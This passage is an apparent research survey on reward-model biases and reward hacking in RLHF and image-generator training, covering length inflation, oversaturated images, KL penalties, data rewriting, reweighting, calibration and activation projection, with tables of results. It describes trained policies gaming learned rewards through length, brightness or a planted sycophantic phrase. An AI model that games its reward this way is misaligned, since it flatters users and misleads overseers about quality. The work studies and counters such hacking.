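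A reward with no peak produces an extreme version of this. *MIRA* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt asked for a black animal and the reward was the picture's brightness. After 50 steps, an existing optimization method had produced an unrealistic, almost entirely white picture. A learned reward would normally penalize such a poor match to the prompt, at least for pictures like those in its training data.

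Early training can improve the outputs before the score becomes unreliable. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 150 steps on their new reward model. PickScore, which they did not use in training, rose along with the reward. This is only moderate evidence that the pictures improved, because PickScore, like the new model, learned from human choices and may share some of its biases. Longer training changed the style and added objects that did not belong in the picture.

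### Length under reinforcement learning in 2023

Singhal and colleagues measured amplification in text directly. They trained policies based on Llama-7B against their reward models for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. Answers became longer in all three settings.

To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each group. The average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each group, estimates the gain unrelated to length.

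The table also compares training with selection. The longest of eight untrained answers shows how much length varies for a single prompt. Multiplying the difference between its length and the average by the correlation between score and length predicts how much longer than average the answer selected by best-of-8 would be.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
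| Longest of eight untrained answers | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Predicted length with best-of-8 | 130 | 228 | 98 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of gain unrelated to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On RLCD, training lengthened answers about as much as best-of-8 would have. On WebGPT, it lengthened them far more than selection would. If the lengths for a single prompt were normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 29 tokens, so training raised the average by 4.5 standard deviations. Best-of-N would need billions of draws to match that.

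The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks because few of the trained policy's answers were as short as the original policy's, leaving little overlap for comparing answers of similar length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, answers averaged 120 tokens and the share was 15.1%. The Stack figure may overstate how much the policy learned besides length, since its answers were already close to the maximum length and could not get much longer.

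Gains that came with length could also include real improvements, such as a useful example or an extra step. Singhal and colleagues examined this by replacing the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models acting as simulated annotators compared each policy's answers with those of the original policy. The table shows how often they preferred the new answers, with the average length in brackets.

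| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Training on length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Training on length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Choosing the longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did almost exactly as well as the learned one in every setting. On WebGPT its answers were half as long, so the 112 extra tokens that the learned reward encouraged added at most two percentage points.

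Length alone does not explain the simulated annotators' choices. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers were longer than those from the length-only policy but did much worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add content to write longer answers. Rewarding length can therefore improve answers indirectly, up to a point. Still, the learned rewards did no better than a word count, despite being trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs.

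If the reward causes the growth in length, a reward that doesn't favour length should not cause it. On Stack, balancing the training data had almost removed the correlation between score and length. Training a policy on the balanced reward model shortened its answers from 203 tokens to 148, so PPO itself doesn't always make answers longer. On RLCD, where balancing had barely changed the correlation, answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82.

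These results all come from policies that are small and reward models that are weak by today's standards. In the Stanford study, the newer reward models' scores correlate much less with length among answers to the same prompt, so a similar experiment today should lengthen answers much less.

### Colour and brightness under image training

Hong and colleagues compared what the image generator Janus-Pro-1B learned from different rewards. They trained it separately on HPS, on an object detector that checks for the requested objects, and on a language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt.

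With HPS as the reward, HPS and aesthetic scores rose while both measures of prompt match fell. PickScore, which is also meant to predict human preferences, did not improve consistently. After about 1,200 steps, the scores began to collapse. The pictures had vivid backgrounds and striking colours, and many were oversaturated. The other two rewards led to simpler pictures centred on the requested objects. Since the generator and training prompts were the same, the difference in style probably came from the rewards.

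Adding the object detector to HPS did not remove the oversaturation. Other faults, including distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs, appeared with every reward, so a preference for colour can't explain them. Hong and colleagues developed an additional reward, ArtifactReward, to penalize such faults.

They judged the colours by eye and did not measure saturation. On a separate benchmark, WISE, the generator trained on HPS did better than the original on every measure, with consistency rising from 0.24 to 0.30, realism from 0.36 to 0.45 and aesthetics from 0.38 to 0.61. Training on a biased reward can evidently make a weak generator better overall while also making its colours too strong.

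Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained four generators on ImageReward at three levels of optimization pressure, equivalent to $\beta$ values of 1, 0.1 and 0.025. They produced 3,000 pictures with each trained generator and calculated average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness. To calculate whiteness, they took the smallest of each pixel's three colour values and averaged these over the picture. They used the same random starting points every time, so differences between the pictures came from the training.

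Pictures became brighter and whiter as the optimization pressure increased, which fits the reports that ImageReward favours overexposed pictures. At the lowest pressure, some pictures still had obvious faults, such as a dog with a malformed face, and higher pressure corrected some of these faults. The measurements compare finished generators, so they don't show whether brightness changed before or after the faults decreased.

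The researchers also extrapolated the effect of training. At each step of generation, they doubled the difference between the trained and original generators' predictions. This generally produced the highest reward scores and the least faithful pictures. For one generator, the highest average brightness was about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 under ordinary guidance. With stronger extrapolation, pictures became very bright and white. The reward models evidently kept giving brighter pictures higher scores well past the point where the brightness looked natural.

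The amount of drift also depended on the starting generator. Beltran-Velez and colleagues first trained some generators to make pictures that look more like real photographs, without using preference data. When they trained these generators on ImageReward, the pictures reached higher HPSv2 scores for the same change in brightness and colour. Training may rely less on brightness to raise the reward when the generator already draws well-formed objects.

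### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty keeps the policy near outputs that the reward model can score accurately, but it also limits how much the policy can learn, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

The normal model shows what the penalty can't do. At the optimum, the divergence from the original policy is $\mathrm{KL} = \sigma_r^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the shifts in score and feature, each in its own standard deviations, are

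$$\text{score: } \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} \qquad\qquad \text{feature: } \rho\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

A stronger penalty reduces the reward gained and the excess of the feature by the same proportion. Two policies that have gained the same amount of reward will therefore have the same excess of the feature, whatever penalty each was trained with. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that when a policy is trained against an automatic checker, the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

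In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) observed this pattern in image generators, which converged on recurring styles, colours and visual templates when trained on preference rewards. A KL penalty slowed the growth in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking at similar reward levels. The researchers report this as an observation, without measurements. They still recommend stopping training early, which has much the same effect as a stronger penalty.

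The penalty did not help in an experiment with text either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies trained from Llama 3.1 8B against a judge built from the language model Qwen3-14B. The researchers trained policies without the penalty and with it at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the policies hacked the reward to a similar extent.

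When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, the effects were mixed. The length of answers almost halved on WebGPT, but on RLCD they averaged 97 tokens instead of 94. In all three settings, simulated annotators chose the answers from the more heavily penalized policy over those from ordinary training only 43% to 45% of the time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training of language models succeeds without any KL penalty.

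A penalty can be more effective if it applies only where the score is probably wrong. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture has the right objects, numbers and positions. One version of their method penalized only the roughly 10% of pictures with the most suspicious scores. It also updated the reference policy periodically so that the penalty did not permanently restrict the generator. They tracked HPSv3 and the diversity of the pictures, neither of which was part of the reward.

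| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Penalty on suspicious pictures | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |

The ordinary penalty preserved HPSv3 and diversity, but the generator gained much less on GenEval. Without results for an unpenalized generator stopped at 0.81, we can't tell from the table whether the penalty did more than early stopping would have. The selective penalty allows a fairer comparison because GenEval reached almost the same level as with no penalty. HPSv3 fell by 1.1 points instead of 2.8. Generators with similar rewards can therefore differ in how much they hack the reward, at least when the penalty depends on how trustworthy each score is.

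The method penalizes a picture if it ranks much higher on the training reward than on two other scorers, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetics predictor. That works well when the training reward is GenEval, which doesn't measure beauty. It would work less well for a preference reward that shares a bias with the other two scorers. If all three gave higher scores to vivid colours, an oversaturated picture would rank high on each of them and the method would not penalize it.

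## Debiasing through the training data and the training objective

A KL penalty limits the damage a biased reward can do but leaves the bias in place. Developers can instead try to remove the bias from the reward model, either by changing the preference pairs or by adding a term to the loss that penalizes any link between the score and the salient feature. The simplest change to the data is to discard pairs until long and short answers win equally often, but when Singhal and colleagues did this on WebGPT, their reward model became barely more accurate than guessing. Newer methods keep the pairs and add to them or reweight them.

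### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the four open reward models they had tested. For each feature, they selected training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. The chosen answer was unchanged and remained the preferred one. If a reward model favours jargon, adding jargon to the rejected answer narrows the chosen answer's lead and raises the training loss. If the jargon adds 1 point to the rejected answer's score and cuts the lead from 2 points to 1, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31. Training can lower the loss again by reducing the points the model gives for jargon.

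The method needs only 500 to 1,000 rewritten pairs per feature. After fine-tuning, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people favoured a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often models favoured it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
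|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

All of the average improvement comes from vagueness and jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for sycophancy and lists to overcorrection, because the models had not favoured these features more than people did.

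The method seems to have lowered the models' overall preference for a feature without teaching them when the feature is useful. People favoured the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs. If a model switched to the shorter answer in a random 15.2% of pairs, it would start agreeing with people in about 66% of those pairs and start disagreeing in the other 34%. Disagreement would fall by 5 points, more than the 3.4 points observed. The same calculation for jargon gives 15 points, compared with the 17 observed. We should expect a general drop in preference when the added feature always loses in the training pairs.

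The new pairs could also introduce their own bias. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer in each pair, so a reward model could learn to penalize traces of that rewriting. This could affect how the model scores ordinary answers, but it would not explain the improvement on the test pairs, where GPT-4o rewrote both versions.

One round of training can reduce bias toward several features at once. After training on 500 rewritten pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the models favoured longer answers 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, and vague answers 38.5% of the time, down from about 61%. Their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies the same method to biases that a program discovers. It also uses a language model to check each pair, and keeps the pair only if the chosen answer is still better in substance and only the rewritten answer shows the bias.

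### Varying length and content separately

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' new pairs, the losing answer is both worse and more biased. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tried to separate the two with one set of rewrites that changes length but not content and another that changes content at a fixed length.

They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini produced about 945,000 rewrites, and a classifier checked whether they had kept the original meaning where they were supposed to. The researchers then built two kinds of training pair:

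1. They shortened the longer answer A to about the length of the other answer, B. If a reference reward model preferred A to B but preferred B to the shortened A, they concluded that A had won because of its length. They added a pair with B as the chosen answer and the shortened A as the rejected one.
2. They made a worse version of an answer without changing its length, for instance by removing details and adding filler. The original became the chosen answer and the worse version the rejected one.

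By this test, 47% of the reference model's preferences depended on length. But the first kind of new label comes from a reward model, not a person. A person who preferred A for its content might well prefer the shortened version too, in which case the new label would be wrong.

The final training set had 412,286 pairs. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model on it and tested the result on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had chosen a much shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%.

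The corrected model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, and its accuracy on the chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The original model's average was also close to chance, at 48.6%. These results show that the model stopped relying on length, but not that it learned to recognize good content.

Kim and colleagues obtained better evidence by training one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then comparing both with Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts the judge's verdicts for differences in response length.

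| Reward model used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Original | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| Corrected | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |
| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |

The corrected reward halved the length of answers and still raised the ordinary win rate. ODIN, an earlier method that Kim and colleagues reimplemented, produced equally short answers that lost far more often, so brevity alone can't explain the improvement. It is unclear how a reward model that does no better than chance on benchmarks could improve a policy this much. Perhaps it learned to detect missing detail, an ability those benchmarks rarely test.

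### Adding ties

Pairs in which a feature always loses can push its bonus below zero. A tie avoids this. Suppose two answers are equally good and differ only in an irrelevant feature, and let $d$ be the difference between their scores. Treating the pair as a tie gives the loss

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$. Training on such pairs therefore reduces the bonus to zero and no further.

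In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each tie would reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features and add the most effective ties first. This reduces that reliance about as much as adding ties at random, but with fewer ties. The calculation requires knowing which features are irrelevant, so they also study a simpler rule based on how unequally the model currently scores the two answers in a tie.

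A tie is the wrong label if careful judges have a preference. If 80% of them prefer a list to the same content in prose, the loss should weight the two orderings by 0.8 and 0.2 rather than one half each, so that training gives the list the correct bonus of 1.39 instead of zero. Bharadwaj, Kim, Moya and their colleagues all set their labels by rule, without measuring these shares.

### Reweighting pairs by their measured influence

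A developer can also keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this with a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork collection. They measured its bias by its losses on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. In the normal comparisons, the right and wrong answers have the same style.

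To find out how each training pair affects those losses, they sampled 400 slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fitted the training data well. If the copies that do better on a particular training pair also tend to do better on the hard comparisons, then giving that pair more weight should reduce the loss on hard comparisons. The estimated influence of pair $j$ on benchmark loss $\phi_i$ is

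$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on that pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance is over the altered copies. The new weights are

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu\big)_j$$

$d\mu$ lists the desired changes in the benchmark losses, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ finds the smallest weight changes that would produce those loss changes if their effects added up. The researchers used $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$ to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on normal and hard ones. About 5% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the chosen and rejected answers for those pairs and retrained the reward model from scratch.

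A second version has separate targets for five subjects at each of three levels of difficulty, which makes fifteen losses. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, three losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

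With three losses, accuracy rose by 14.2 points where style opposes correctness and fell by 14.0 points where style agrees with it. This trade-off is what we should expect from removing a style bonus. Suppose a right answer leads a wrong one by $m$ on average because of its content, the more elaborate style adds a bonus $b$, and other differences add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. Accuracy is then

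$$\text{easy: } \Phi\Big(\frac{m+b}{s}\Big) \qquad \text{normal: } \Phi\Big(\frac{m}{s}\Big) \qquad \text{hard: } \Phi\Big(\frac{m-b}{s}\Big)$$

The bonus lowers the model's accuracy on hard comparisons and raises it on easy ones, so shrinking it must move both scores towards the score on normal comparisons. If the bonus disappeared and nothing else changed, the model would score about 71% on all three. The accuracy lost on easy comparisons would be accuracy that came from a cue unrelated to correctness.

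By this rough model, reweighting cut the style bonus from $0.67s$ to $0.23s$, while the lead from content fell from $0.48s$ to $0.40s$. The reward model became less biased but no better at recognizing right answers, and its overall accuracy on RM-Bench stayed about the same. Better data can improve both bias and accuracy. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite a Skywork model trained on 26 million curated pairs, which scores 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5% on the three levels. Its style bonus works out at $0.39s$ and its lead from content at $1.49s$, so style rarely decides the outcome.

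The average also hides large differences between subjects. Reweighting with three losses nearly closed the gap between easy and hard comparisons for chat, but had almost no effect on code. It also made the reward model much worse on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where it should score a helpful answer above a refusal. When the helpful answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

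Because each weight belongs to a specific pair, the researchers could look for the cause. They found 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favor of an answer at least twice as long. Their weights averaged only 0.27. Setting these weights back to 1 and retraining reduced the drop in accuracy from 44 points to 13, without reducing the gain on hard comparisons. The version with fifteen losses avoided most of the drop without this change, but its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell further.

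The weights depend on more than length. In a single run, the researchers based them only on how much longer the chosen answer was than the rejected one, at a similar overall strength. Accuracy fell by 41 points on easy comparisons and rose by 30 on hard ones, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. They did not tune this version, so weaker weighting might do better.

The researchers used RM-Bench both as the target and as the measure of the result, so the gain may partly reflect a fit to that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but they had consulted it when choosing their settings. Estimating the influences took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips. The same weights also raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

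### Separating length from quality inside the model

Some methods change the training objective and leave the training pairs as they are. *ODIN* (Chen et al., 2024) gives the reward model two final layers, or heads, that together learn to predict people's choices. The objective rewards correlation with length in one head's output and penalizes it in the other's. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other. This adds very little computation, and Chen et al. report that it eliminated the correlation between reward and length and improved the policy.

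Later comparisons have been less favourable to ODIN. Kim and colleagues' version scored 46.3% on the votes where people chose a much shorter answer, up from 24.9%, but the policy trained on it won less often than the starting policy. Zhao and colleagues point out that ODIN measures the link between score and length by ordinary correlation, which detects only straight-line relationships. They found that scores rise steeply with length among short answers and then level off.

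### Fitting the length bias and then removing it

Zhao and colleagues' own method uses the small network that they trained to predict scores from length alone. Let $f(\mathrm{len}(y))$ be its prediction and $\rho$ the correlation between predictions and scores across a batch of answers. After ordinary training of the reward model, the method alternates between two steps:

$$\text{small network: maximize } |\rho(r, f)| \qquad\qquad \text{reward model: minimize } |\rho(r, f)| + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$$

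where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The small network looks for any curve that relates score to length, and the reward model learns to remove it while still predicting people's choices. The two take turns every eight steps, so the small network can find any dependence that remains.

The researchers trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on Anthropic's dialogues. They compared their method with ODIN and with a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token. The table breaks down accuracy by whether people had chosen the longer or shorter answer.

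| Method | Qwen, longer chosen | Qwen, shorter chosen | Gemma, longer chosen | Gemma, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Bias fitting narrowed the gap from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 points to 3 for Gemma, with little change in overall accuracy. This is the same trade-off as on RM-Bench, but it is harder to interpret because the labels are people's choices, not correct answers. If people chose longer answers partly for good reasons, a sound reward model would be more accurate on pairs where they chose the longer answer, and closing the gap completely would overcorrect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may not be entirely independent of length.

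Bias fitting improved the policies modestly. With best-of-8 selection from a Qwen policy, its length-controlled win rate against the unselected policy was 72.6%, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary reward model and 71.4% for ODIN. The selected answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 148 for the ordinary reward model. After DPO on labels from each reward model, the win rate was 62.2% for bias fitting and 58.6% for ordinary training, and the answers were about a third shorter with bias fitting.

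### Making scores independent of a chosen feature

Even if the average score is the same at every length, the scores of long answers could be more spread out, and best-of-N would then select long answers more often. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, address this by comparing whole distributions of scores. They sort answers into $M$ groups by the feature, such as ranges of length, and train the reward model on

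$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in group $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Mannering and colleagues' adjustment for attractive faces relies on the same idea of independence, but it corrects a finished score. A second version of the penalty compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. Long answers can then score higher overall if people chose them more often.

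Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the penalty by planting a stock phrase in the training data. The chosen reply began with "Yes, you are right" 80% of the time, and the rejected reply did so 20% of the time. They then trained policies and generated 50 replies to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The basic penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the version that treats chosen and rejected replies separately reduced it to 19.8%. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but the user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so it didn't test whether the penalty stops a model from agreeing with a mistaken user.

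For length, stronger penalties led the reward model to rank shorter answers higher. At their best settings, the resulting policies also did better than those trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty.

The penalty's effect on accuracy is hard to predict. On film reviews, policies trained with the separate version of the penalty classified about 59% of reviews correctly, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the basic penalty. On restaurant reviews, both versions raised accuracy well above that of the ordinary model.

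Independence is also necessary but not sufficient for an unbiased score, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues note. A reward model could favour long answers to some questions and short answers to others, and the distributions might still match. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves another loophole because it ignores any amount added to the scores of all answers to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore satisfy a penalty on the link between length and score by lowering all its scores for prompts that usually get long answers. This would not change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy did change on pairs that share a prompt, so their reward models did not satisfy the penalty through this loophole alone.

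### Little equivalent work for images

Comparable work on image reward models is hard to find. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) adds training pairs to improve visual reasoning. It uses the LAION aesthetics predictor to check that the generated images remain attractive, so it treats the preference for beauty as worth preserving. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) corrects the preference data for reward models that handle both text and images, but the biases it targets are text style and answer order.

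Other researchers leave the image reward models unchanged and combine them with other scores. Hong and colleagues report that adding ArtifactReward to the training reward consistently reduced visible faults and made pictures more realistic. Yuan and colleagues found that combining several reward models produced more balanced inpainting results, probably because their biases partly cancelled out. HPSv2 leads to brighter and more vivid pictures than PickScore, so averaging the two may give more moderate results. But averaging would not remove a bias that the models share, such as the preference for attractive faces.

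The methods for text should be easier to apply to colour and brightness in images than to length, because recolouring an image produces an accurate counterfactual pair with almost no effort. People do like slightly stronger colour, so it would be a mistake to treat every such pair as a tie. Developers could instead train the reward model to predict the share of people who preferred each version.

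## Correcting a finished reward model

Changing the data or the objective requires retraining the reward model, which developers can't always do. They may have downloaded a finished model without its data, or noticed the bias only after a policy had begun to exploit it. They can still correct the model's scores, its internal activations or the weights of its final layer. For images, they can also combine several scorers.

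### Subtracting the score that length predicts

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. But length affects scores more among short answers than among long ones, so no single rate suits every length. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead estimate how the bias varies with length. They assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length.

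To estimate the bias at a given length, they take a collection of scored answers and fit a straight line to those of similar length, giving more weight to the closest lengths. They then refit the line several times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from it. Let $\hat r(\ell)$ be the fitted score at length $\ell$. The corrected lead of one answer over another is

$$\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big) - \big(\hat r(\ell_1) - \hat r(\ell_2)\big)$$

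Suppose a long answer scores 3.0 and a short one scores 2.5. If answers of those lengths average 2.2 and 1.2 respectively, length alone predicts a lead of 1.0 for the long answer. Subtracting that from its actual lead of 0.5 puts it 0.5 behind the short answer.

The method needs no human labels, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points, with larger gains for the more biased models.

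Huang and colleagues assume that the true rewards are the same on average at every length. If longer answers really are better on average, the correction removes reward they deserve. Suppose answers of 300 words deserve 0.6 more than answers of 100 words because they cover more of the question, and a biased reward model gives them 1.0 more. The correction should subtract 0.4, but the regression can estimate only the total difference, so it subtracts 1.0 and leaves the longer answers 0.6 too low. Bu, Huo and colleagues, in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, likewise argue that earlier length corrections reduced accuracy by ignoring the legitimate influence of length on people's preferences.

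Shinoda and colleagues tested the correction on two reward models using RM-Bench. It removed almost all of the bias from GRM, which then had similar accuracy on the easy, normal and hard comparisons (69.5%, 70.2% and 67.0%). It overcorrected FsfairX, whose accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy comparisons and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard ones. The rough model in the previous section implies that FsfairX's style bonus of $0.60s$ became a penalty of $0.30s$.

 

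The curve also mixes answers to different prompts. If some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores for reasons unrelated to length, the regression counts the difference in scores as length bias, which may explain part of the overshoot.

### Removing a direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* describes a correction inside the reward model. It relies on the finding that hedging lies mostly along one direction in the activations. For hedging, the method has four steps:

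1. Take a few hundred questions and write each answer twice, once plainly and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
2. Run both versions through the reward model and record the last internal state, from which the final layer computes the score.
3. Average the states of the hedged answers, subtract the average for the unhedged ones, and scale the result to length 1.
4. For every new answer, remove the part of its state that lies along this direction before computing the score.

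With $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ for the two averages, the direction $p$ and the corrected state $h'$ are

$$p = \frac{\bar h_+ - \bar h_-}{\lVert \bar h_+ - \bar h_- \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1, which removes the whole component. To correct several biases at once, the researchers first make the directions perpendicular to each other.

Real states contain a thousand numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose hedged answers average $(1, 5)$ and unhedged ones $(4, 1)$. The difference is $(-3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $p = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose also that the final layer computes the score as $h_1 - 0.5h_2$.

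| Answer | State | Score | Corrected state | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hedged | (1, 5) | −1.5 | (3.04, 2.28) | 1.9 |
| Average unhedged | (4, 1) | 3.5 | (3.04, 2.28) | 1.9 |
| Correct, hedged | (3, 6) | 0.0 | (4.8, 3.6) | 3.0 |
| Wrong, unhedged | (3, 1) | 2.5 | (2.4, 1.8) | 1.5 |

The correction removes the average penalty for hedging, and the correct answer now outscores the wrong one. But it also removes any real difference in quality that lies along $p$.

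The researchers built the length direction from the padded and concise solutions to arithmetic problems. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each model's accuracy changed when a correct solution was padded and how much it fell when the correct answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Padding, before | Padding, after | Lost to hedging, before | Lost to hedging, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
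| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |

The same procedure reduced both DeBERTa's bonus for length and the newer models' penalty for it, but DeBERTa still chose the correct solution only about 46% of the time.

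After the correction, how the models scored hedging also depended more on whether they had ranked the answers correctly. On academic questions, Skywork Llama had scored the unhedged version of a correct answer higher almost every time. After the correction, it did so 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 33.7% of the time when it had not.

Removing the whole component can discard useful information. In a test with stated confidence ratings, it lowered Skywork Llama's correlation between favouring high confidence and being right from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing only half the component left the correlation unchanged. For Skywork Qwen 8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.

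Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction and fell to 69.3% with the length correction. A statistical test rules out a loss of 5 points or more. That is a lenient standard, since 5 points is the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

They also compared projection with Huang and colleagues' calibration, using each to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Calibration reduced the average correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, as designed. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12 with calibration and fell to 0.04 with projection.

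On arithmetic problems, projection raised the accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%, while calibration lowered it to 61.2%. Nearly all of projection's gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy with the four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less.

### Biases that one direction does not capture

Projection failed on sycophancy, removing most of the useful agreement but almost none of the harmful agreement. The researchers built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggestion. Averaged over four collections of questions, the AllenAI model followed wrong suggestions 52% of the time before the correction and 50% after it. When the model had first been wrong and the user was right, it followed the suggestion 82% of the time before the correction and 28% after it.

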